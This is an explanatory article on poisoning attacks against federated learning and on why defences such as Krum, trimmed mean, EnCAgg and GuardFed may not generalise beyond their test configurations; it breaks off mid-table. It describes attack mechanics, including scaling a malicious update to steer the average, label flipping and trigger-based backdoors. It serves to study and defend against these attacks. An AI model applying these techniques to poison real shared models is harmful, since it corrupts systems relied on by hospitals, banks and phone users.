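# Federated learning defences built for specific configurations, and why their test results may not generalise

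## Federated learning, poisoning and what counts as a configuration

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties, called clients, hold and do not pool. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only an update, the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a new model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with the photos and typed text on people's phones in mind. Google now uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for credit risk.

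The server cannot see the clients' data, so it cannot check that an update came from honest training. A client can spoil the model for everyone by sending corrupted updates, which is called poisoning. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, usually with experiments in which the defence works. But these experiments are run in particular settings, and the defence may fail in others.

### One training round

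Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round into five steps:

1. The server selects clients. If they are phones, it may accept only those that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client computes an update from its own data.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them by an aggregation rule. The undefended rule is a plain average.
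5. The server applies the result to the model, and the next round begins.

Malicious clients interfere at step 3, and most defences do their work at step 4.

McMahan and colleagues defined two training algorithms that differ in step 3. Write $w_t$ for the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of examples on client $k$, $n$ for the total over the clients in the round, and $F_k$ for the average loss on client $k$'s data. In FedSGD each client computes a single gradient, $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, and the server takes one step of size $\eta$:

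$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

In FedAvg each client starts from $w_t$ and takes many such steps alone, one for each small batch of its data, until it has gone through the data $E$ times. It ends with its own model $w^k_{t+1}$, and the server averages these models:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$$

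If a client makes one pass with its whole local dataset as a single batch, $\Delta_k = -\eta g_k$ and FedAvg reduces to FedSGD. With 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes, a client takes 240 steps before it sends its update. McMahan and colleagues found that such local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. An attacker then has fewer rounds to act in, but honest clients' models can diverge further between rounds.

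How far they drift depends on their data. If researchers assign examples to clients at random, the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), and the expected loss on any client equals the loss over all the data. Real clients' data are heterogeneous because one person's photos are not a random sample of everyone's. Researchers often imitate this by drawing each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$, where a smaller $\alpha$ makes the mixes more lopsided.

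A study may not run exactly the algorithm it names. In *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that some studies of data poisoning claim to use FedAvg but run FedOpt, a variant in which the server multiplies the average update by its own learning rate. Those studies set the rate to 1, which gives the same model as FedAvg when clients are weighted equally, but any other rate would give a different model.

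### Silos and devices

Cross-silo federations are made up of organisations. Avent and colleagues put their size at 2 to 100 clients, and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds. Almost all clients are available in every round, the server can address each one by name, and a client can keep information between rounds.

Cross-device federations connect up to $10^{10}$ phones and similar devices. A typical application selects 50 to 5,000 devices a round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. The server has no client identifiers, a given device will probably take part only once, and 5 per cent or more of the selected devices drop out before they finish.

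An attacker who controls one of ten hospitals takes part in every round and contributes a tenth of the average (if the datasets are equal in size), while one who controls a single phone among ten million may never contribute. The difference also matters to the defender, because any method that compares a client's update with its earlier ones works only if that client has taken part before.

Many other deployments are possible, and simulations often fall somewhere between these two. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is meant to test attacks under practical cross-device conditions. It simulates 100 clients and selects 10 per round. The sampling resembles a phone deployment, but the population is at least 10,000 times smaller, and each client takes part about once every ten rounds.

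### Ways to poison a model

An attacker can corrupt a client's data or its update. In data poisoning, the client trains as instructed but on corrupted examples. The simplest case is label flipping, where, with ten digit classes, every 2 is relabelled as a 7, every 3 as a 6, and so on. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, for instance by computing an honest gradient $g$ and sending $-\lambda g$.

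A plain average gives no protection against this. Suppose $m$ clients with equal weight take part, one of them malicious, and the honest updates sum to $S$. The malicious client can make the average equal any vector $v$ by sending $mv - S$. Late in training, honest updates become small and largely cancel, so the attacker can get close to $v$ by sending $mv$, without knowing $S$. Model replacement, one of the attacks in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, relies on this kind of scaling.

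Poisoned data affect the server only through altered updates, so a defence that stopped every model-poisoning attack would also stop data poisoning. Data poisoning still deserves its own tests because, as Avent and colleagues point out, an attacker may be able to corrupt the data on far more clients than it could corrupt the software on.

Attacks also differ in aim. Untargeted poisoning lowers accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor causes errors only on inputs that carry a trigger or belong to a chosen group. For example, the attacker can add a small mark to pictures of green cars and label them as birds, or omit the mark and teach the model that all green cars are birds. Ordinary accuracy barely changes, so testers report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. The two aims can overlap, since a backdoor whose chosen group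 covers every test input is an untargeted attack.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as its goal. Some attacks need only the attacker's own clients. Others require knowledge of the honest clients' updates from the same round, or of the aggregation rule. An adaptive attack is one designed around the particular defence it faces. Chen and colleagues doubt that an attacker could use honest updates in practice, because it would have to wait for the slowest honest client before computing its own update and might then miss the deadline.

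### What a defence does, and what it must know

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) classifies defences by whether the server filters, reweighs or modifies suspicious updates. Trimmed mean and Krum both filter. Trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each parameter, discards a fixed number from each end and averages the rest, while Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. FLTrust reweighs, giving an update more weight the more closely its direction matches that of an update the server computes on its own small dataset. Norm clipping, for example, modifies updates by shrinking any that are longer than a threshold $M$ to length $M$.

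Most defences do this before the server averages the clients' updates, or replace the average with another rule. A few act after averaging. Ensemble methods, for instance, build many models from different subsets of clients and combine their predictions by vote. Others work outside aggregation. Ditto changes how clients train locally, and FedRecover starts after training and estimates the model that the honest clients would have produced alone.

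Each of these methods depends on certain conditions in the system where it runs. Zhang and colleagues tabulate the requirements of their 17 defences. Many require the number $f$ of malicious clients among $n$ to stay within a limit. Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$ and Bulyan, which adds a second, parameter-by-parameter filter to Krum, requires $4f + 3 \le n$, so with 50 clients Krum's condition allows 23 attackers and Bulyan's allows 11. Three defences require a record of earlier rounds, and FLTrust requires clean data at the server. Nearly all require access to individual updates, which is unavailable under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

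The 17 defences make conflicting assumptions about data, so no way of splitting the data among clients satisfies all of them. Ten assume i.i.d. clients, and six are meant for both i.i.d. and heterogeneous data. The remaining one, FoolsGold, assumes that clients differ, because it treats close similarity between updates as a sign that one attacker controls the clients that sent them.

### Robustness as a function of the configuration

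A configuration is the full set of choices under which someone runs a test. Khan and colleagues sort test set-ups into six components: dataset, distribution, algorithm, deployment type, attack and evaluation. Chen and colleagues add the attacker's participation, the model's architecture and differences in the clients' hardware and connections. With the attack kept apart, the list comes to roughly this:

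| Component | Two possible choices | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Handwritten digits; colour photographs | An easy task can stay accurate under attack with no defence |
| Split | i.i.d.; Dirichlet with $\alpha = 0.5$ | Scattered honest updates give malicious ones cover |
| Model | Small convolutional network; transformer | The same attack can behave differently on another architecture |
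| Training algorithm | FedSGD; FedAvg | Sets the number of rounds and the drift between honest clients |
| Clients | 50, all in every round; millions, 1,000 per round | Decides whether the server can keep a history of each client |
| Attacker's share and schedule | 20 per cent, always present; 1 per cent, present when sampled | Sets how many malicious updates arrive together |
| Server's knowledge | Updates only; updates and a clean dataset | Makes some defences possible and others not |
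| Metric | Accuracy in the last round; average over the last tenth of rounds | One reading can catch a brief swing |

The share of clients an attacker controls is easy to confuse with the schedule on which malicious clients take part. Suppose a test places four malicious clients among the ten in every round. If the server draws its ten at random from 100, Chen and colleagues calculate that the attacker must control about 70 of the 100, rather than 40, to have at least four present in a round with 99 per cent probability.

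Measured robustness is then a function $R(d, a, c)$ of a defence $d$, an attack $a$ and a configuration $c$. For untargeted poisoning, $R$ can be the accuracy that remains under attack. For backdoors, it has to combine accuracy with resistance to the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues divide accuracy under attack by accuracy without it, then add one minus the ASR, so a perfect defence scores 2. A high $R$ alone is weak evidence that the defence works, because the plain average may do equally well against the same attack in the same configuration. In that case, the high score is due to the data or a weak attack. The informative quantity is therefore $R(d, a, c) - R(\text{average}, a, c)$.

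An experiment gives the value of $R$ at one point. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers 2,040 points, which is only eight configurations for each pair of its 15 attacks and 17 defences. These eight combine two datasets, two training algorithms and two levels of heterogeneity. All clients take part in every round. Each dataset has its own model, so a difference between the datasets might be a difference between the models. FoolsGold's runs on the photographs failed because the hyper-parameters did not suit the setting, so some points have no value.

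A claim of general robustness concerns a whole region $\Omega$ of configurations and a whole class $\mathcal{A}$ of attacks:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A},\; c \in \Omega} R(d, a, c) \;\ge\; \tau$$

for some acceptable level $\tau$. The lowest value among the tested points can only be equal to or higher than the true minimum. One bad point therefore refutes the claim, and no number of good points proves it without some argument about the untested ones. Such an argument has to come from the mechanism, that is, from knowing which features of the setting the defence relies on. Attack papers face the mirror image of this problem: a low $R$ at a few points, perhaps with attackers present in every round, does not make an attack dangerous across the region where real systems operate.

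### Overfitting to a configuration

Overfitting to a configuration means choosing or tuning a method so that its measured robustness depends on features of the test setting that other settings lack. The term comes from statistics, where a model overfits when it captures chance patterns in its training data. This can happen without cheating. A researcher who tries twenty variants of a defence on one dataset with one split, and publishes the best, has fitted the defence to that dataset and split. Researchers can detect overfitting by removing the suspected feature, keeping everything else fixed and checking whether $R$ falls sharply. The same test works for an attack, but $R$ recovers instead.

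It is legitimate, however, to limit a defence openly to a stated setting. If its designers say it is for twenty hospitals that all take part in every round, its failure on phones does not contradict their claim. Avent and colleagues ask researchers to state such limits precisely, particularly when a method relies on clients that keep state and never miss a round. An operator must also be able to check the limit. The number of hospitals is easy to check, but how much their data differ is harder to establish when the system is designed so that nobody sees the data.

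Overfitting also differs from an implementation error. If the code trims the wrong values, the experiment has tested a different defence, and correcting the code changes the result in the original configuration. An overfitted result remains after such corrections, and other people can reproduce it exactly if they use the same configuration.

An invented case shows how little has to change. Eleven hospitals, nine honest and two malicious, train a model to recognise a lung disease, and the server takes the median of their updates for each parameter. One parameter must rise for the model to learn the disease, and both malicious hospitals send $-5$ for it.

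Suppose first that the honest hospitals see similar patients and send $0.80, 0.85, 0.90$ and so on up to $1.20$, which average $1$. A plain average over all eleven hospitals would be about $-0.09$, so the attack would push the parameter the wrong way. The median of all eleven is $0.95$, close to the honest average, so the defence passes.

Now suppose that four of the honest hospitals never treat the disease and send 0, while the other five send $1.8$. The honest average is still 1, the attack and the attacker's share haven't changed, and the plain average is still about $-0.09$. Without the attackers, the median would be $1.8$. With them, the median is the sixth of the eleven sorted values, which is 0, so the model learns nothing about the disease.

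## What defence papers usually test on

In the hospital example, the median failed because one feature of the data changed. Researchers would catch such a failure if their experiments varied that feature, so it matters what they usually vary. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviews the experiments in 50 defence papers, recording the datasets, how the data was split among clients, the training algorithm and the attacks. *Decoding FL Defenses*, the extended version from February 2025, also covers the deployment type and whether each paper reports results for individual clients.

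The reviewers describe the 50 papers as top-tier work and, in the 2023 version, as work from the previous five years. They give no search terms, list of venues or rules for inclusion. Their list contains a paper from 2016 and several preprints, so neither description is quite accurate. The 2025 version still covers the same 50 papers.

The reviewers had to use some judgement to classify the papers. For instance, the paper on a defence called TDFL never names its training algorithm, so the reviewers inferred FedAvg from the pseudocode. A paper can also fall into several categories, for example if it uses both i.i.d. and Dirichlet splits.

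### The shares, and a check of them

Most of the 50 papers test on at least one of a few image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. FEMNIST has 671,585 handwritten characters from 3,400 people, and each writer is a client, so the data are heterogeneous without an artificial split.

The table sets the shares that the reviewers state beside a count of the entries in their own appendix.

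| Component | Practice | Stated share | Count in the appendix, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST | About 30% | 35 use it; 7 use nothing else |
| Split | i.i.d. data | About 50% | 22, and one marked "both" |
| Training algorithm | FedSGD | About 40% | 20, and one marked "both" |
| Deployment | Cross-device | 24% | Several entries are blank |
| Attack | Simple attacks only | About 40% | 11 to 20, depending on the definition |
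| Evaluation | Per-client results | 4% | 1 |

The MNIST figure is the least reliable. In the 2025 abstract, Khan and colleagues write that around 30 per cent of the papers "solely use" MNIST, but the share in their own appendix is 14 per cent. In 2023 they made a weaker claim, that 30 per cent base most of their conclusions on MNIST alone. That may well be right, since some papers use several datasets and still run most of their experiments on MNIST. But it depends on the reviewers' opinion of which experiments support a paper's conclusions, which readers can't check from a table.

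The figure for attacks also depends on a definition. The reviewers count four attacks as naive: random noise, flipped labels, flipped signs and flipped bits. Eleven papers use only these, and three more add an equally crude attack, such as sending a zero gradient. The total reaches 20, or 40 per cent, only by including six papers that test a backdoor alongside naive attacks. Including them is reasonable for a review of untargeted poisoning, but those six papers did test a harder attack.

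Khan and colleagues also state that over 95 per cent of the papers ignore the strongest known attacks. One of their two examples of such attacks was published by two of the reviewers in 2021. At least 20 of the 50 papers date from 2020 or earlier, so their authors could not have used it.

The i.i.d. share may understate the problem. Six papers use a split called FCJ, after its inventors Fang, Cao and Jia, which the reviewers list separately from i.i.d. data. FCJ sorts the clients into as many groups as there are classes. The data differ between groups but are i.i.d. within each group. With 100 clients and ten classes, each client shares its data distribution with about nine others, which helps any defence that looks for agreement between clients.

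These choices tend to occur together. Of the 20 papers that use FedSGD, 16 also use i.i.d. data, compared with six of the 29 that use FedAvg. Thirteen of the 20 don't have the word "federated" in their titles and are described as work on distributed learning or robust optimisation in general. If one owner shuffles a dataset across machines in a data centre, i.i.d. data and one gradient per round are sensible test conditions. Such a paper misleads only when someone cites it as evidence about phones or hospitals, so part of the problem the review found comes from how people cite these papers rather than from the experiments.

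Not all of these habits make a defence look better than it is. Digit datasets, i.i.d. data and simple attacks raise its measured robustness, but FedSGD tends to lower it by giving the attacker more rounds. Khan and colleagues object to FedSGD for a different reason: a weak starting point makes a new defence look more necessary than it is. Cross-silo tests don't bias the results if the defence is meant for silos. Without per-client results, a good average can hide a few clients for whom the model is useless.

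The review has other limits. One team chose and coded the papers, and it reports no second, independent coding. At least one entry looks doubtful, because the appendix lists RSA under i.i.d. data although the paper's title describes the defence as robust on heterogeneous datasets. The shares also describe only what researchers tested, and a narrow test can still lead to a correct conclusion. The reviewers reran only three defences (trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover) to see whether conclusions change, all against untargeted attacks.

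### Two recent defences

The review's sample ends around early 2023. Two later papers provide examples of current evaluations, but two are too few to show whether the field has changed.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for servers that already know a few clients to be honest. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, groups nearby points into clusters and keeps the cluster that belongs with the known honest clients. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect fairness between demographic groups as well as accuracy. The server trains a reference model on its own small dataset, then scores each client by how well its update agrees with that model and how equally its predictions treat the groups. It drops clients that score below a threshold.

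| Component | EnCAgg, May 2026 | GuardFed, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST, CIFAR-10, news recommendation (MIND) | Reoffending (COMPAS) and income (Adult) records |
| Split | Not stated | Dirichlet, $\alpha = 5000$ and $\alpha = 5$ |
| Training algorithm | One gradient per round, as in FedSGD | Several local steps, as in FedAvg |
| Deployment | 20 or 50 clients, all in every round | 100 clients, 20 per round |
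| Attack | Three published attacks and one adaptive attack | Two published attacks and two combinations of them; none adaptive |
| Evaluation | Accuracy and ranking quality of the shared model | Accuracy and gaps between demographic groups |

EnCAgg and GuardFed avoid some of the old testing habits. Both use datasets other than MNIST, including some that aren't images. EnCAgg tests its defence against attackers who know fully how it works, while GuardFed uses FedAvg and compares two data splits.

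Other habits remain. Neither team reports results per client. GuardFed's fairness scores compare groups such as men and women across the whole test set, which is a different matter from whether the model works for each participant. Li and colleagues call their setting cross-device, but it has 100 clients. They also call $\alpha = 5$ highly heterogeneous. For a task with two labels and a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, the share of one label on a client has a standard deviation of

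$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\alpha + 1}}$$

With two classes and $\alpha = 5$, the standard deviation of a client's class share is about 15 percentage points, so a typical client has between 35 and 65 per cent of its examples in one class. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the standard deviation would be about 35 points, and many clients would have examples almost entirely from one class.

EnCAgg's measured benefit against one attack depends heavily on the dataset. The attack, A Little Is Enough, shifts malicious updates slightly away from the honest average so that they don't stand out. With up to 10 per cent of clients malicious, accuracy on MNIST is 97.42 per cent with undefended averaging and 98.23 per cent with EnCAgg. On CIFAR-10 it is 37.07 per cent with undefended averaging and 81.01 per cent with EnCAgg. The defence therefore adds 0.8 points on MNIST and 44 on CIFAR-10, so the MNIST result alone gives almost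 no evidence of whether it works.

That makes the adaptive test weaker than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues don't name the dataset, but it is almost certainly MNIST, because EnCAgg scores 97.51 per cent with 10 per cent of clients malicious, while their CIFAR-10 model reaches only about 82 per cent with no attack. Undefended averaging scores 95.47 per cent in the same test. The gap is more informative with 60 per cent of clients malicious, where EnCAgg scores 94.67 per cent and undefended averaging 73.11. Still, the attack designed to break EnCAgg was probably never tried on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where accuracy could fall much further.

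### How narrow testing produces overfitting

Most defences have settings to choose. In EnCAgg, one is a number $r$ between 0 and 1 that determines how close two updates must be to count as neighbours. The designers use $r = 0.2$. They also tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two of the attacks and both malicious fractions from their main experiments, and accuracy held steady between 0.1 and 0.3. The main image results therefore don't independently test that choice. The news results are better evidence, because the designers kept $r = 0.2$ and report no sweep on that dataset.

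GuardFed has a setting $\tau$ that controls how heavily unfairness counts against a client. Li and colleagues varied it on the income data under one of their own attacks, and at $\tau = 50$ the model broke down completely. They advise choosing $\tau$ according to how much fairness matters for the task. The researchers could see the results under attack, but an operator would have to choose without knowing which attack was coming. Li and colleagues also don't give the threshold below which the server drops a client, so another team would have to find its own.

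Researchers have less reason to tune the method they hope to beat than to tune their own. FedRecover, for example, reported that an attack cut trimmed mean's accuracy on MNIST from 96 to 81 per cent. When Khan and colleagues switched to a well-tuned FedAvg, accuracy fell only two points, from 98.7 to 96.7 per cent. Most of the damage FedRecover was meant to repair came from the choice of training algorithm and its settings.

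Research teams also copy settings from earlier papers, which is sensible for each team because it makes results comparable. In their 2023 review, Khan and colleagues call the fractions of malicious clients in most defence papers unreasonable for practical systems, but use 20 per cent themselves to match earlier work. The GuardFed paper also uses 20 per cent and describes it as a realistic upper bound. Khan and colleagues also point out that real cross-silo medical datasets have only a handful of clients. With four hospitals, 20 per cent is less than one hospital, so the usual setting cannot be applied, and they left such datasets out. When a whole field reuses the same digit images and the same malicious fraction, it is in effect searching for methods that do well under those conditions.

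Chance makes such a search look more successful than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a defence that are all equally good, with a true average accuracy of $\mu$ under attack. Random starting weights and random client selection make each run differ from $\mu$ by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 2$ points. If the team runs each variant once and keeps the best score, that score will on average be

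$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le 20} s_i\Big] = \mu + \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 20\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{19}\,dx \;\approx\; \mu + 1.87\,\sigma$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With $\sigma = 2$ the winner appears about 3.7 points better than it is. If the team then runs an equally good rival once, the rival beats the winner only when it has the highest of 21 equivalent scores, which happens one time in 21. The new method comes out ahead about 95 per cent of the time, with no real advantage at all.

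Rerunning the winner with new random seeds removes this kind of luck, but not overfitting. Suppose the variants would be equally good on average across many configurations, but also differ in how well they suit this dataset and split, again with a standard deviation of 2 points. The combined standard deviation is then about 2.8, and the best of 20 appears 5.3 points above average. Repeated runs reduce that by about 2.6 points, but the other 2.6 remain until someone changes the configuration.

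Publication can have the same effect even if no single team tries many ideas. If 20 groups each test one idea and only the group with the best score writes it up, the selection is the same as if one group had tested all 20 and reported the best. Khan and colleagues reviewed papers that researchers had chosen to release, so the shares they report don't account for defences that failed and were never released.

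Selection of this kind matters more when the claimed advantage is small. On CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent of clients malicious, EnCAgg beats its closest rival, FLGuardian, by 0.63 points under one attack and 0.46 under another. Zhang and colleagues report no run-to-run spread. If the spread were only half a point, picking the best of 20 equal variants would produce a lead of 0.9 points by chance, so these margins are weak evidence that EnCAgg is the better method. With 60 per cent malicious, EnCAgg keeps about 80 per cent accuracy under the same two attacks, while every rival falls to about 20 per cent or below. Selection could not plausibly produce a gap of 60 points. A likelier cause is that most of the rivals rely on an honest majority, while EnCAgg's server starts with a list of clients known to be honest.

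## Aggregation rules that assume clients hold similar data

The oldest robust aggregation rules require most clients to be honest and the honest clients to send similar updates. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean come from research on distributed learning, which normally assumes that every machine draws its data from the same source, so honest machines' updates differ only through sampling noise. That literature calls a machine "Byzantine" if it may send anything, whether because of a fault or an attacker.

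### Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) show in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that any sum of updates with fixed non-zero weights has the same weakness as the plain average. Two attackers can also defeat a rule that picks the one update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other sends that average. The server picks the second attacker's update because the average minimises total squared distance.

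Krum avoids this by ignoring remote vectors. For each update $V_i$, the server finds the $n-f-2$ closest other updates, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of malicious ones, and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

The arrow means that $V_j$ is among those closest updates. The server applies the update with the lowest score and throws the rest away.

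Blanchard and colleagues prove a guarantee for honest updates that are independent draws from one distribution. Its mean is the true gradient $g$, and the expected squared distance of a draw from $g$ is $d\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. If $2f+2<n$ and

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta(n,f)^2 = 2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)$$

then Krum's output points, on average, close enough to the direction of $g$ for training to make progress.

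At several steps, the proof relies on honest updates being close together. Every honest update has expectation $g$, so the average of any few of them can be used to estimate $g$. Two honest updates have an expected squared distance of $2d\sigma^2$, so if the rule selects an honest update, it is probably near $g$. If the rule selects a malicious update, that update's score is no higher than any honest one's. Each honest update also leaves $f+1$ others outside its neighbourhood, at least one of them honest, so a malicious update inside the neighbourhood is no farther away than some honest update outside it. The distances between honest updates therefore limit how far a selected malicious update can be from $g$, and this limit loosens as those distances grow.

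The guarantee requires honest updates to be very close together. With 50 clients and 10 attackers, $\eta$ is about 19.6, so the true gradient must be almost 20 times as long as the typical deviation of an honest update. Blanchard and colleagues suggest larger batches, since averaging over $b$ examples divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{b}$. If the deviation for one example is as long as the gradient itself, a batch of 386 is enough. But larger batches only reduce sampling noise. They give a hospital a better estimate of its own gradient, which may differ from other hospitals' gradients.

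### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, whereas Krum compares whole updates. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse both when each of $n$ clients holds $s$ examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution. They show that, for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a single minimum), no algorithm can have an error that shrinks faster than

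$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\left(\frac{f}{n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

leaving aside constants, logarithms and the number of parameters. Trimmed mean matches this rate. The median has an additional error of order $1/s$, which is harmless if each client has at least as many examples as there are clients.

The factor $1/\sqrt{s}$ relies on the assumption that clients hold similar data. It is the typical distance between one client's gradient and the true one, and it shrinks as clients collect more data only if they all sample the same distribution. As long as fewer than half the clients are malicious, the median lies between two honest values, and so does every value that trimmed mean keeps, provided the server trims at least $f$ from each end. This is true for any data, but it only places the result somewhere within the range of honest values. That range narrows as $s$ grows if the data are i.i.d.,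 but it stays wide on heterogeneous data however many examples each client has.

Yin and colleagues also assume that the noise has bounded skewness, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. Averaging over $s$ examples then makes each client's gradient nearly symmetric, and the remaining asymmetry produces the $1/s$ term. The handwriting dataset FEMNIST has about 198 examples for each of its 3,400 writers. Even if the writers were i.i.d., $1/s$ would be about 0.005, four times the ordinary sampling error of $1/\sqrt{ns}$, or 0.0012. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls the assumption about the noise's shape a strong one. If the noise has only bounded covariance, the error of both rules can be $\sqrt{d}$ times the best possible, which is a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

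### One parameter, five clients

A small example shows what happens when the cluster is missing. Five clients each send a value for one parameter, and the server allows for one attacker, so trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values.

| Updates | Honest mean | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and a malicious −10 | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
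| 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, all honest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, trimmed mean discards $-10$ and $1.1$ and averages the rest, so the attack has almost no effect. In the bottom row there is no attacker, but all three rules return 0. If the data of the client that sent 5 stay the same, the server will keep discarding its value, and the model will never learn patterns found only in that client's data.

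The rules differ in how much of an unusual client's update they discard. Trimmed mean and the median treat each parameter separately, so they may discard a client's values for some parameters and keep them for others. Krum selects one client's update and discards the rest, so that update alone determines how the whole model changes.

### Trimmed mean on easy and hard images

Khan and colleagues tested trimmed mean on four image datasets with 20 per cent of clients malicious. They used an attack by Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong, which pushes every parameter in the opposite direction to honest clients' updates. On MNIST with FedAvg, the loss of accuracy was small, though they give it as under 1 per cent in one place and two points in another. On CIFAR-10, the loss reached about 50 per cent, but they don't say whether that means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy.

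In another CIFAR-10 run, this time with AlexNet, accuracy fell from 70.8 to 42.7 per cent, a drop of 28 points, or 40 per cent of the original. On FEMNIST, it fell from 82 to 66 per cent, and accuracy for most individual writers ended up below the average.

Khan and colleagues attribute the gap between datasets to the difficulty of the task. They also observe that honest updates on MNIST lie close together, which fits the theory, since an attacker who must stay within the narrow range of honest updates can do little harm. But they used a small convolutional network for MNIST and the deeper ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, so the architecture may explain part of the gap. Their comparison also doesn't include averaging without a defence, so the MNIST result can't show that trimming helped.

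Overall accuracy can also obscure which classes an attack harms. In the AlexNet run, the attack reduced accuracy on one of the ten classes from 75.8 to 17.3 per cent. After Khan and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the examples of the other nine classes, the same attack reduced accuracy on this class only from 86.2 to 64.3 per cent. Overall accuracy under attack rose from 42.7 to 48 per cent, but the average over classes was only 27 per cent. On an unbalanced dataset, trimmed mean can therefore appear more robust even when the model is nearly useless for most classes.

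### Two kinds of "non-i.i.d."

The two common recipes for artificial heterogeneity, FCJ and Dirichlet, produce quite different clients.

A setting $b$, called the bias, controls how much FCJ's groups of clients differ. With $C$ classes, the experimenter sends each example to the group for its own class with probability $b$, and to each other group with probability $(1-b)/(C-1)$. With ten classes, $b=0.1$ gives i.i.d. data. If $b=0.9$ and 100 clients share the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, each client gets about 500 images, and about 450 of them belong to one class.

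Under a Dirichlet split, each client gets its own mix of classes, so there are no groups of matching clients as there are under FCJ. In Khan and colleagues' version, clients also hold different amounts of data, and many have no examples of some classes. Khan and colleagues compared both splits with real federated datasets and found that the Dirichlet split resembles them more closely. Neither split covers every difference between real clients. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers have paid little attention to differences in inputs, such as handwriting style, or in data quality.

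Khan and colleagues tested trimmed mean under both splits on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothes. As before, 20 per cent of clients were malicious and used the attack by Fang and colleagues.

| Split | Setting | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCJ | $b=0.1$ (i.i.d.) | 89% | 84% | 5 points |
| FCJ | $b=0.9$ (most uneven) | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
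| Dirichlet | $\alpha=0.5$ | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Dirichlet | $\alpha=0.1$ (most uneven) | 86% | 59% | 27 points |

A paper that tested only FCJ at its most uneven setting would report 75 per cent accuracy on "highly non-i.i.d. data". A paper that used a Dirichlet split could describe its data the same way but would report 59 per cent, or 51 per cent under a stronger attack that adapts to the honest updates in every round.

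It is tempting to conclude that the Dirichlet clients were simply more lopsided, but by one measure they were less so. If someone picks two examples at random from one client, the chance that they share a label is about 81 per cent under FCJ with $b=0.9$. Under Dirichlet with $\alpha=0.1$ and ten classes it is

$$\frac{\alpha+1}{C\alpha+1} = \frac{1.1}{2} = 55\%$$

on average. The accuracies without an attack agree with this, since FCJ costs trimmed mean five points between its mildest and most uneven settings and Dirichlet only two. What makes the Dirichlet split dangerous must be something other than the share of a client's main class.

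Khan and colleagues' explanation is that honest updates vary more when each client has a different mix of data, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish. Unequal client sizes could also contribute. Trimmed mean gives a client with 20 examples the same weight as one with 2,000, and small clients send noisier updates, which also widens the range of honest updates. Khan and colleagues did not test a Dirichlet split with equal client sizes, which would separate the two explanations.

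### Several attacks at once

For a broader check, the table shows accuracy with FedSGD from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, averaged over eight untargeted attacks. The averages also seem to include one run without an attack, because the benchmark's separate tables for attacks and defences agree only if that run is counted. In the heterogeneous setting, the data is split among clients using a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=0.5$.

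| Rule | MNIST, i.i.d. | MNIST, heterogeneous | CIFAR-10, i.i.d. | CIFAR-10, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
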